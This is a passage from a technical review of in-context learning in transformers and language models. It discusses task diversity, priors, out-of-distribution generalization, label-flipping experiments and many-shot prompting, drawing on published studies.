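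The two findings are compatible. Suppose a network's distance from ridge falls from 0.30 to 0.25 while its distance from dMMSE falls from 0.60 to 0.50. It has become more like ridge, as Raventós and colleagues observed, but its distance from dMMSE has fallen by more, so its relative position has shifted towards dMMSE. Wurgaft and colleagues think such networks would probably start to lose their ability to generalize if trained for long enough. They say the time needed could approach infinity when there are so many tasks that the two predictors almost agree. So the disagreement is mostly about what would happen if training continued past the end of the experiments.

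The theory that Carroll and colleagues use also implies that networks should always move from ridge to dMMSE eventually, because with enough data even a small loss advantage outweighs any fixed difference in complexity. Above the threshold, however, their networks stayed near ridge. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity and insufficient training as possible reasons but reach no firm conclusion.

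Gibson and colleagues found evidence that a network's capacity affects whether it generalizes. Their experiments with Markov chains showed two thresholds for the number of training chains, K. Below the lower threshold, the network memorized the chains without ever learning the best general method. This threshold depends on which circuit forms first, because that circuit determines what the network does next. Between the thresholds, the network generalized for a while and then memorized. The generalizing phase lasted longer as K approached the upper threshold, K₂, roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)², so halving the distance to K₂ would make the phase about four times as long. Above K₂, the network apparently could not store and retrieve any of the chains reliably, and it seemed to generalize indefinitely.

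Cagnetta and Christensen reach a similar conclusion for their topic model. They argue that the network always switches to specialized prediction with enough data, unless a limit on its parameters or training prevents it. They also object to calling this "memorizing", because the specialized predictor stores the topics rather than the training documents and still has to predict new documents.

A lack of data probably doesn't explain the regression results. A list of 2¹⁵ tasks contains about 262,000 numbers, while the standard network of Raventós and colleagues saw about two billion examples. An ideal learner could have worked out the list from far fewer examples. Something about the network or its training must have kept it from using this information.

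### How the tails of the training distribution matter

The number of training tasks is only one aspect of diversity. Two distributions can produce equally many tasks but differ in how often they produce extreme ones. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove that this affects how fast an ideal Bayesian learns an unusual task. After T examples, the expected difference between the tasks the learner considers likely and the true task is at most about

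C × log(1 / prior density of the true task) / T

where C is a constant, plus a term that depends little on the prior. The logarithm makes the tails of the prior important. Consider a task six standard deviations from the average. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1, the logarithm is 18.9. Under a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, which has much heavier tails, it is only 7.7. To get this part of the limit down to the same level, the learner with the Gaussian prior needs about two and a half times as many examples. If the prior density is zero, the error need not vanish at all.

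Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on regression tasks drawn from distributions with the same variance but different tails. When every training sequence could have a new task, networks trained on light-tailed distributions did best on test tasks near the center, and those trained on heavy-tailed distributions did best on tasks far from it. With few training tasks, heavy-tailed training lost its advantage on those far tasks. Extreme tasks are rare even under a heavy-tailed distribution, so a small training set contains few examples from which the network can learn the shape of the tails.

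Azizian and Hasan's theorem about tails assumes that the network has become the ideal predictor for the full distribution, so it does not explain why a network trained on a finite list of tasks would become one. They suggest that text containing many rare kinds of task might similarly make language models more robust, but their experiments used only numerical data.

### Where does the wider prior come from?

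Part of the reason is that the training tasks are a sample from the wider distribution. With 32,768 tasks, the average of each of the eight numbers in w is typically within about 0.006 of its true value, and the variance can be estimated nearly as accurately. A learner could therefore infer a Gaussian prior from the tasks and store it as a few numbers instead of 262,000. But the tasks are equally consistent with a prior that allows only those 32,768 tasks, and that prior gives a lower training loss. So something about the network or the way it is trained must favor the Gaussian prior.

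A simple version of this idea is that the network stores its training tasks imprecisely, so that each one blurs into a small region. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each task in dMMSE with a Gaussian cloud, using the cloud width that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred estimator, so imprecise memory is not enough to explain its performance.

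A better explanation may be that the general method is easier to learn. In the topic model of Cagnetta and Christensen, the best prediction for a new topic is

probability of a word = (times it has appeared + 1) / (words so far + vocabulary size)

For a coin, with a vocabulary of heads and tails, this rule predicts heads with probability 4/5 after three heads. The same rule works for every topic. With a vocabulary of 32 words, a network must learn 32², or 1,024, numbers to turn word counts into predictions. A specialized predictor for 512 topics needs nearly 16,000. This difference explains why networks learned the general rule first when there were many topics. In both theory and experiment, the amount of training data needed to learn the general rule did not depend on the number of topics.

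Gibson and colleagues found a comparable difference inside their networks. The networks that generalized had an induction circuit, a pair of attention-head types that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts what followed them. The circuit pools all these occurrences to estimate the probabilities of an unfamiliar chain directly from the prompt. It does not need to store individual training chains, so its predictions are not limited to them. As long as the number of training chains was above the lower threshold, the circuit formed after about the same number of training steps.

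On this view, a network learns a general procedure because that procedure works on many training tasks. The procedure's predictions correspond to some prior, but the network doesn't need to represent a wider prior explicitly. The training tasks affect which procedure the network learns but don't limit the tasks on which the procedure works.

If this is right, the prior a model acts on could extend beyond the distribution behind the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested this by leaving a region of tasks out of training. Their regression tasks were points on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained each network only on tasks within a set angle of one pole, then tested it on the entire sphere. Networks trained within a small angle did well on new tasks in their own region but poorly elsewhere. Networks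 trained within an angle of at least about 120°, or 135° with noisy outputs, did about equally well everywhere.

These regions cover most of the sphere. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the area and a 135° cap more than 99%. But with the 120° cap, a task near the opposite pole is still at least 50° from every training task. A Bayesian with the training distribution as its prior could never move its estimate closer to such a task than the edge of the cap. The networks did better than this even when trained only on tasks from a 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of the sphere, although they were then far from optimal.

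Goddard and colleagues trained a further 480 networks, varying both the angle and the number of training tasks. Networks trained on few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the training region. Networks trained on many tasks generalized within the region when it was small and to the whole sphere when it was large. The number of tasks and their spread therefore have separate effects. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior, if any, would reproduce the networks' behavior outside the training region.

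## What happens when a task lies outside everything the training covered?

When all of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses are wrong, more data usually makes the learner more confident in the least wrong one. The posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence, which is the one with the lowest average log loss. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved a version of this for independent observations, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended it to much larger families of hypotheses.

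A trained network need not behave this way. Its training loss hardly depends on how it handles tasks that never appear in training, so researchers have to determine its behavior on them by experiment. Small transformers often handle unfamiliar inputs or parameters well but mostly fail on unfamiliar kinds of function.

### The least wrong hypothesis

Each toss of the strictly alternating coin depends on the one before, so theorems about independent observations don't cover it. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) proves a similar result for dependent data. Under its conditions, a hypothesis loses its posterior probability if its divergence from the truth grows faster per observation than the best available hypothesis's does.

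On the alternating tosses, the fair coin has a log loss of 1 bit per toss. The 90% coin has a loss of 0.15 bits on each head and 3.32 bits on each tail, an average of 1.74 bits per toss. Each head-tail pair therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the fair coin by about 2.8. The learner becomes practically certain that the coin is fair and keeps predicting heads with probability 0.5. It can't detect the problem from its losses, because it would also lose exactly one bit per toss if the coin were fair.

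If two hypotheses are equally wrong, the learner may never settle on one. *A Research Question*, a note by the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, considers training data from coins that land heads either one third or two thirds of the time, followed by a test coin that is fair. Every head doubles the odds in favor of the two-thirds coin, and every tail halves them. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten, in which case the learner considers one coin at least 1,000 times as likely as the other. Later tosses can reverse this. Equal weight on the two coins would give the right forecast, 0.5, and an average log loss of 1 bit per toss, compared with 1.085 for either coin alone, but Bayes' rule does not keep the weights equal.

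With infinitely many hypotheses, a Bayesian learner may never converge to the least wrong one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes cases in which the learner keeps most of its probability on bad hypotheses forever, even though a better one is available. Convergence therefore depends on conditions that a given problem may not meet.

### Why training does not settle the question

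Huszár asks what a transformer trained on the two coins would do with the fair one. It could follow Bayes' rule, predict better than Bayes' rule would, or produce garbage. A long, evenly balanced sequence is very unlikely under both training coins, so the network's predictions on it have almost no effect on the training loss.

*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry et al., 2024) demonstrates the problem with a small artificial language. The researchers trained transformers on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The prompt "abaa" never occurs in this language, but a transformer still has to continue it. In 43.7% of such cases, averaged over 20 training runs, the continuation made the numbers of a's and b's equal, although the training loss did not reward this. The researchers then trained one model with extra examples that encouraged the behavior and another with extra examples that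 discouraged it. All three kinds of model reached the same test loss, but they differed widely in how often they balanced the letters.

Training constrains a network's answers to rare prompts almost as little as its answers to prompts that never occur. Suppose that one training text in a million resembles a given kind of prompt, and that the network assigns the right answer there a thousandth of the probability it should. Its loss on each such text rises by about 10 bits, but its average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits per text. Reizinger and colleagues prove a general version of this for the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues. For any KL divergence above zero, some model is within that divergence of the ideal predictor but still gives the wrong answer on sufficiently long prompts.

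The claim that a network would keep applying Bayes' rule to unfamiliar data is therefore an extra assumption about the network and its training. It is a reasonable guess if the network's circuits carry out the update, since the same circuits will process unfamiliar prompts. Feder and Urbanke's experiment with scrambled tokens supports the assumption, because the transformer failed almost exactly as a closed Bayesian predictor would. The regression networks of Goddard and colleagues are evidence against it, because they did better on tasks beyond their training region than any Bayesian predictor with the training prior could.

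### Four ways to be outside

A task can differ from the training tasks in at least four ways, and a Bayesian with the training prior handles some of them better than others.

| What is new | Example | Position of a Bayesian with the training prior |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A familiar linear function, but with only positive inputs | The right function is in the hypothesis space |
| Parameters | A linear function whose coefficients lie outside the training range | The form is right, but the coefficients have a prior of zero |
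| Combination | The sum of a line and a wave, after training on each separately | The parts are in the hypothesis space, but their sum is not |
| Family | A quadratic function, after training on linear ones | No hypothesis has the right form |

### New inputs

In regression, the posterior depends on how probable the outputs are, given the inputs. If the inputs carry no information about the function, the input distribution cancels out of Bayes' rule, so an ideal Bayesian would update correctly on any inputs. A network that fails on unfamiliar inputs has therefore not fully learned the Bayesian rule.

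*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) tested a transformer trained on linear functions with 20 inputs. At test time, the researchers stretched the input distribution in some directions, confined the example inputs to a region where each coordinate keeps the same sign, or added noise to the outputs. The transformer's errors rose gradually and stayed close to those of least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function. Other researchers found that their transformers failed when the inputs changed. Goddard and colleagues suspect that those networks had seen too little variety in training. In their own experiments, generalization changed, somewhat noisily, as the training data became more diverse.

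If each training task comes with its own typical inputs, the inputs in the prompt affect the posterior over tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, analyze an ideal predictor for such data. Its posterior favors training tasks that predict the prompt's outputs well, but also tasks whose usual inputs resemble those in the prompt, so unusual inputs can lead even a correct Bayesian predictor to the wrong task. When they gave four training tasks almost equal errors on the test data, the tasks with more similar inputs got more weight.

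### New parameters

Goddard and colleagues' networks needed a training cap of about 120° to generalize to the whole sphere, whether they had two, three or ten layers. Unlike the task-diversity threshold, this angle did not rise with the number of dimensions. When the networks had to sort inputs into two classes, a similar shift to generalizing occurred at about 135°. Networks trained on caps of at least 45° also handled coefficient vectors shorter than any they had trained on.

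*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that networks can handle any task within the span of their training tasks, meaning any weighted sum of them. When the training coefficient vectors came from two subspaces, such as two separate lines in a plane, the networks also learned vectors between the lines if the prompt was long enough, even though those vectors had a prior density of zero. The limit set by the span could also explain why transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all their training tasks in an experiment discussed by Goddard and colleagues, but it can't be the whole explanation. Vectors in even a 15° cap span the entire space, yet networks trained on such small caps did not generalize beyond them.

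*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* examines how a network's activations differ between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In one experiment, each task is a six-sided die with its own probabilities, and training uses a fixed set of dice. For a familiar die, the activations are a mix of the stored task vectors, weighted by each die's posterior probability. For an unfamiliar die, the network relies on statistics of the prompt, such as how often each face has come up. It represents these statistics in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors, and these directions appear only if training includes enough dice. The same network can therefore infer which stored task applies or estimate a new task of the same kind.

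This ability has limits even in linear regression. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. The transformer did poorly when the distribution of the target values changed. Gradient descent would not have been affected, so the transformer had evidently not learned a general-purpose algorithm. A different architecture, trained to carry out accurate steps of gradient descent, had 10,000 times less error on the unfamiliar targets.

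Some parameters are possible in training but very improbable. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) trained a network on waves with an average frequency of 1. Frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 had a total probability of less than one in ten million, which is at most about 100 cases in a billion training sequences. The network handled moderately rare frequencies well but broke down at the extremes. Misspecification can't explain this, because the extreme frequencies had a positive prior. An ideal Bayesian would need about 23 bits of evidence to overcome a prior of one in ten million, and a handful of noise-free examples would have provided more than that.

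### A prior supplied in the prompt

If unfamiliar parameters cause trouble because training fixed the prior, one remedy is to supply a prior in the prompt. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* does this by putting 20 extra datasets before the one of interest. Each comes from a different task, but all the tasks share a prior. In the basic version, a task is a list of eight coefficients drawn from a normal distribution whose mean varies between −8 and 8 across prompts. A transformer trained on such prompts can estimate the mean from the extra datasets and apply it to the new task.

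When the mean lay within the training range, the transformer's predictions closely matched those of a hierarchical Bayesian learner, which has a prior over priors. When the mean lay outside that range, the transformer did better than the Bayesian learner on short prompts, because the Bayesian learner's prior gave means beyond 8 zero probability. Goddard and colleagues found the same kind of extrapolation.

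The paper also varied how often tasks had extreme coefficients, using Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails at lower degrees of freedom. A transformer trained only on a light-tailed prior, with about 20 degrees of freedom, still did well at 2.7 but did poorly at 1 or below, where the distribution has no mean. Performance there improved only when training included heavier tails. The hierarchical Bayesian succeeded and failed in almost the same cases, so in this test the transformer generalized mostly as Bayes' rule would with a slightly wrong prior.

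A prior over priors enlarges the hypothesis space, but that space is still fixed in advance. Averaging over the possible priors gives a single, broader prior, which the extra datasets update by ordinary conditioning. In the basic version, every prior covers only linear functions. If all 20 extra datasets came from quadratic functions, a Bayesian of this kind would look for the linear prior that fitted them least badly.

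A bad prefix can also make predictions worse. In a test on real temperature records, the training data came from the first half of 2019 and the test data from the second half. Adding two extra datasets raised the mean squared error from 0.007 to 1.254, although it had slightly lowered the error on validation data from June. With training data from the whole year, the extra datasets improved predictions, including predictions for 2020.

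### New combinations

Yadlowsky and colleagues trained one network on straight lines, one on waves and one on both. The network trained on both did well on either kind of function. They then tested all three on weighted sums of a line and a wave. The network trained on lines came close to the best-fitting line, as a Bayesian whose prior contained only lines would. The network trained on both did reasonably well when one part dominated the sum, but made erratic predictions when both parts contributed substantially.

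In the noise-free version of this test, the Bayesian posterior is eventually undefined. After enough examples, no line or wave passes exactly through all the points, so every hypothesis has zero likelihood and computing the posterior would require dividing zero by zero. With noise, a Bayesian could still choose the line or wave that fits least badly. Yadlowsky and colleagues report similar results with noisy outputs, so the undefined posterior is probably not the main reason for the erratic predictions.

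A combination of operations that looks new may not be. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that different sequences of operations can compute the same function. For example, sorting a list and then finding its most common element gives the same answer as finding the most common element directly, so a network that has learned the direct version can solve the "new" combination without combining anything. The paper finds that such equivalences encourage networks to learn shortcuts. It also notes that earlier studies found anything from limited to perfect generalization, depending on the type of function and the number of steps.

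### New families

Wang and colleagues tested networks on families of functions missing from their training. They trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small transformer, on each of three families with 20 inputs: linear functions, quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs) and the outputs of small neural networks. They tested each copy on all three families, with up to 100 examples per prompt.

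Each copy did very well on its own family. On another family, its error approached that of a model from the family it was trained on, fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. So the copy trained on linear functions behaved like linear regression even on quadratic data. Its error also peaked at about 20 examples, a known weakness of linear regression. At that point there are as many examples as coefficients, so a linear function can pass through every point, but if the data aren't linear, it may need badly wrong coefficients to do so.

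A linear learner can learn little from quadratic data, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose y = x² and the inputs come from a standard normal distribution. The best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of 0, because positive and negative inputs cancel out. As the learner sees more examples, its slope approaches 0, and it ends up predicting 0 for every input, with a mean squared error of 3. The same cancellation happens in 20 dimensions.

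Wang and colleagues also increased the number of linear training tasks from 1,000 to 1,000,000 in tenfold steps, well past the task-diversity threshold, and found no improvement on quadratic functions or neural networks. Task diversity can help a network learn the family its training tasks come from, but in this experiment that benefit did not extend to other families.

They also trained a network on all three families together and tested it on four new ones: weighted sums of square roots, weighted sums of cubes, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and neural networks with a different internal function. On each test, its error was close to that of the best single-family network. We would expect this from a Bayesian that gives most of its posterior to the least wrong family.

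The comparison relies on average errors, and two methods can have the same average error but make different predictions. Recovering a network's implied coefficients, as Panwar and colleagues did, would be a stricter test. The neural-network family also includes the linear functions, though as improbable members. Its networks use the function ReLU(z), which equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a network with just two such units can reproduce any linear function.

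In a related test, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model, sequences of word vectors in which a random linear rule assigned each input vector to one of ten label vectors. Even with about 1,000 examples, its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when input-label pairs repeated, so that it could look up the answer. A GPT-2 trained on a smaller version of the task learned to solve it, so transformers can learn this kind of task when trained on it. But the rule used only 30 of the 4,096 numbers in each word vector, and training on ordinary text does little to teach a model to treat those numbers as separate inputs. The failure is therefore good evidence that Llama-3-8B could not learn this rule from a prompt, but weaker evidence that it cannot learn new rules expressed in words.

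## Do examples in a prompt teach a new task or point to a known one?

Nobody can list the tasks behind a large language model's training text, so researchers can't hold one out as they do with small transformers. They instead change the labels of the examples in a prompt and check whether the model's answers change too. The results indicate that examples help a model recognize a known task and can also teach it a new mapping from inputs to labels, especially if the model is large and the prompt has many examples. But a mapping can be new to a model and still lie within its prior, so learning one is not by itself evidence against the Bayesian account.

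### Recognition and learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish two abilities in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, a model uses the inputs and labels in the prompt to identify a familiar task, but not which label belongs to which input. It then relies on what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, the model learns the mapping from inputs to labels from the pairs in the prompt.

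Suppose the examples are film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". An ideal model with only one of the two abilities would respond to altered labels as follows:

| Labels in the examples | Recognition only | Learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct answers | Correct answers |
| Random | Correct answers | Guesses |
| Flipped | Correct answers, as if nothing had changed | Flipped answers |
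| Arbitrary, such as "foo" and "bar" | Guesses | Answers that follow the examples |

### Random, flipped and arbitrary labels

The first large test seemed to favor recognition. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text usually lowered them more, by 3 to 16 points. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. This fits Xie and colleagues' idea that a prompt locates a concept the model already has.

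In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels on the examples in the prompt, using 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples should score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of GPT-3 models fell to about 50% but no lower. The flipped labels must have affected even the GPT-3 models, because their accuracy would not have changed if the examples had only pointed to a known task.

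Large models also did better than small ones with arbitrary labels. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another and the labels were "foo" and "bar", Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored well above it.

Pan and colleagues compared the two abilities on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples, and even a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, accuracy rose with both. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with the correct ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition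 is associated with worse in-context learning.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, point out that random labels had seemed almost harmless partly because accuracy records only a model's top answer. If the probability of the right label falls from 0.95 to 0.60, accuracy stays the same. They therefore measured log-likelihoods, which random labels made worse on all nine tasks for LLaMA-2-70B. On one sentiment task the log-likelihood fell by 0.51, which means that the probability of the right label was typically about 40% lower. The drop also grew with the number of examples, so short prompts had hidden much of it.

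Kossen and colleagues also used private messages between two of the paper's authors to build a task whose answers no model could have seen. The models had to identify who wrote each message, and all but one did better than chance. Telling authors apart is a familiar kind of task, but the models had to learn these two writing styles from the prompt.

### Why flipped labels are harder

In the same experiments, models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than correct ones but faster than flipped ones, as we would expect if they start with a prior favoring the usual meanings. However, their uncertainty leveled off at a higher value with flipped labels than with correct ones. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples can't fully overcome preferences from pretraining.

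Ordinary conditioning on a fixed mapping would not level off like this. Suppose the familiar mapping starts 1,000 times as probable as the flipped one, and each example favors the flipped one by nine to one. After four examples the flipped mapping is more probable, and after ten the familiar one has almost no probability.

One possible explanation is that models discount older examples, as Gupta and colleagues found with coin tosses. If every earlier example keeps 75% of its weight each time a new one arrives, the examples together never count for more than four at full weight. The probability of the flipped mapping would then level off at about 0.87, however long the prompt. Kossen and colleagues also found that models give recent examples more weight. When a prompt switched halfway between correct and flipped labels, in either order, the models favored whichever mapping came last.

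Bigelow and colleagues also applied their formula, which allows later examples to count less, to flipped labels for financial news. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behavior on held-out data, but the model needed many more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona.

### Newer models

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same effect of size in other model families, and Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, reproduced it within the Qwen3 family. Gao and Gao gave each model twelve examples with labels such as "animal" and "food", either assigned normally or swapped. They measured a margin, the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. The margin is R + P with normal labels and R − P with swapped ones, where R is the part that follows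 the examples and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words. The 8-billion-parameter model had margins of 6.74 and 1.05, so R is 3.90 and P is 2.85.

| Qwen3 base model | Follows the examples (R) | Follows word meaning (P) | Margin with exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

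Larger models therefore favor the usual meanings more strongly, but their ability to follow the examples grows faster with size. In an instruction-tuned version of the 4B model, both were about 2.5 times as large as in the base model, and their ratio was nearly the same. Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning made PaLM less able to follow flipped labels.

Gao and Gao also traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn arbitrary labels. Attention heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence, such as "animal", to the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, heads in later layers attend to the label positions that hold the new sentence's class, and copy those labels into the answer. In one test, replacing an example sentence with one from the other class changed the margin by −2.87, compared with 0.08 for a different sentence from the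 same class.

In this circuit, the link between class and label is new, but the model must already be able to recognize the classes. Pan and colleagues anticipated something like this when they conceded that task learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model maps the patterns in a prompt back to concepts from pretraining.

The circuit depends on attention, but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that Mamba models, which have no attention, can also learn flipped labels. How hard flipped labels are to learn also depends on the task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, and found that when "yes" and "no" were swapped, prompting alone did badly and fine-tuning did much better.

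Label meanings still mattered in some larger models of 2026. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) asked models to name which of two disturbances researchers had applied to their activations. With one example, Qwen3-32B did better when the prompt used the correct names than when it swapped them. Gemma 4 31B had a similar but much weaker preference. None of these studies tested the largest models of 2026, and the trend with size suggests that they would follow flipped labels more readily.

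### One Bayesian model with both behaviors

In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee show that a Bayesian learner with a fixed prior can first retrieve a known task and later learn a new one. In their model, pretraining tasks are linear functions that form clusters, each with a Gaussian distribution around a center. Examples update the posterior by changing the probability of each cluster, which Lin and Lee call re-weighting, and by moving the cluster's center towards the data, which they call shifting.

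In the earlier example, the only possible slopes were +1 and −1. Suppose each is now the center of a narrow cluster of possible slopes with variance 0.01. The noise variance is still 0.25, the true slope is still 0.2, and every example is still x = 1, y = 0.2. After n examples, the center that started at +1 has moved to (100 + 0.8n)/(100 + 4n).

| Examples | Probability of the +1 cluster | Its center | Overall estimate of the slope |
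|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The first few examples mostly re-weight the clusters. The learner settles on the cluster nearer the true slope, and its estimate gets worse. With more examples, that cluster's center shifts towards the true slope. The shift is possible because the prior density at the true slope, eight standard deviations from the nearer center, is tiny but not zero. Under the original prior, which had no spread around +1 and −1, the estimate would have stayed at 1.

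Lin and Lee use this to explain why a few examples can be worse than none. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3's accuracy on the LAMBADA test was 76.2% without examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Lin and Lee also tested GPT-4 on an altered version of addition. When they scored its answers by ordinary addition, the error rate fell from 75.0% without examples to 33.9% with two, then rose to 85.1% with 16. When they scored its answers by the altered rule, the error rate was still 95.9% with two examples but only 16.8% with 16.

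GPT-4 evidently recognized addition first and learned the altered rule later, as the theory predicts. Any learner that initially favors addition and gradually adjusts to the examples would do the same, so this isn't strong evidence for Bayesian inference in particular. But it does show that learning a mapping from examples is compatible with a fixed prior.

Mao and colleagues consider Pan and colleagues' measure too narrow because it is based mainly on how accuracy changes when labels are altered. They count a skill as new only if it was absent from pretraining. By that standard, following flipped labels might not be new, since ordinary text contains codes, irony and games in which words swap meanings.

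### Hundreds or thousands of examples

Early studies could fit only a few dozen examples into a prompt. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, used up to 3,000. For a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long prompts, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five classification datasets. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because one dataset sorts banking questions into 77 categories and ten examples can't illustrate them all.

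Bertsch and colleagues favor the explanation that extra examples make the prompt more likely to contain a similar case, rather than helping the model work out a general rule. When they let each example attend mainly to others nearby, and only the final question to the whole prompt, accuracy was nearly the same as with full attention. Selecting the most relevant examples for each banking question, instead of choosing at random, improved accuracy by 51.5 points with one example but by only 4.9 with 1,500, probably because a long random prompt already contains relevant cases.

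Longer prompts also made the models less sensitive to random reordering, which changed less than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with ten. But grouping 1,169 examples by label still lowered accuracy by 25.7 points on one dataset. A Bayesian who assumes the examples are independent would ignore their order.

Finding similar examples in the prompt is not enough for every task. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) tested 12 long-context models. The best did well with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens on tasks that could be solved by finding similar examples. When a task required information from all the examples, many models got much worse at 16,000 tokens. Classification and summarization improved with more examples, while translation and reasoning showed no clear trend.

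### Learning numerical functions

With numerical functions, researchers can again calculate what a Bayesian would predict. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) drew smooth and rough functions from Gaussian processes and gave language models up to 49 noisy examples of each. They mainly tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared the models' errors with those of Gaussian process regression with the correct prior, and with those of a predictor that copied the output of the nearest example.

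The language models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian process regression, the Bayesian reference, as examples accumulated, and stayed well below those of the copying rule. The two larger models did about as well as each other and better than the smallest. Beating the copying rule is weak evidence of learning, and approaching the Bayesian reference is better evidence. The paper gives the functions and the noise the same variance, 0.001, and a copied output includes its own noise, so always answering zero, the average of these functions, would do at least as well as copying.

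On some rapidly varying functions, the models had lower errors than Gaussian process regression. No predictor can beat the correct posterior on average, so this probably happened by chance or because the regression didn't match the correct posterior.

Akata and colleagues also asked which prior best explained the models' predictions. For functions of one input, the predictions were most probable under a prior that favors rough functions. But rough priors give wider predictive distributions, so they can make almost any set of predictions look plausible. Even predictions from a smooth Gaussian process seemed to come from a rough one. After the researchers corrected for this, smoother priors sometimes fitted the language models' predictions better, though these predictions still seemed to reflect a prior for functions that change over short distances. Further training on smooth functions shifted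 the models' predictions towards smooth priors and reduced their errors.

Small transformers trained only on linear functions could not learn quadratic ones. The language models succeeded on many kinds of curve, which suggests that their effective prior over functions is much broader. Their success does not show that they added anything to that prior, because a Gaussian process with a fixed prior can also approximate a wide variety of curves.

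### Translating a language from one grammar book

Kalamang is a newly documented language with almost no text online, which makes it a more realistic test of learning from a prompt. A benchmark by Tanzer and colleagues (2024) gives a model a 500-page grammar of Kalamang and tests how well it translates to and from English. Their results suggested that a model could learn to translate from the book. But the book contains both explanations of grammar and over 1,000 translated sentences, and the benchmark did not separate their effects.

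In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the book and tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 sentences. They scored the translations with chrF++, which is based on how many characters and words a translation shares with a reference.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
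| Translated examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples account for most of the improvement, even though they make up less than a fifth of the book. When Aycock and colleagues added word-by-word grammatical notes to the translated sentences, the score for translation into Kalamang rose to 33.7, almost as high as with the whole book. About 800 tokens of selected example sentences scored higher still, at 38.9. Aycock and colleagues conclude that the model could not use grammatical explanations effectively for translation. On their own, the explanations roughly doubled the scores, but they added little once the model had the examples.

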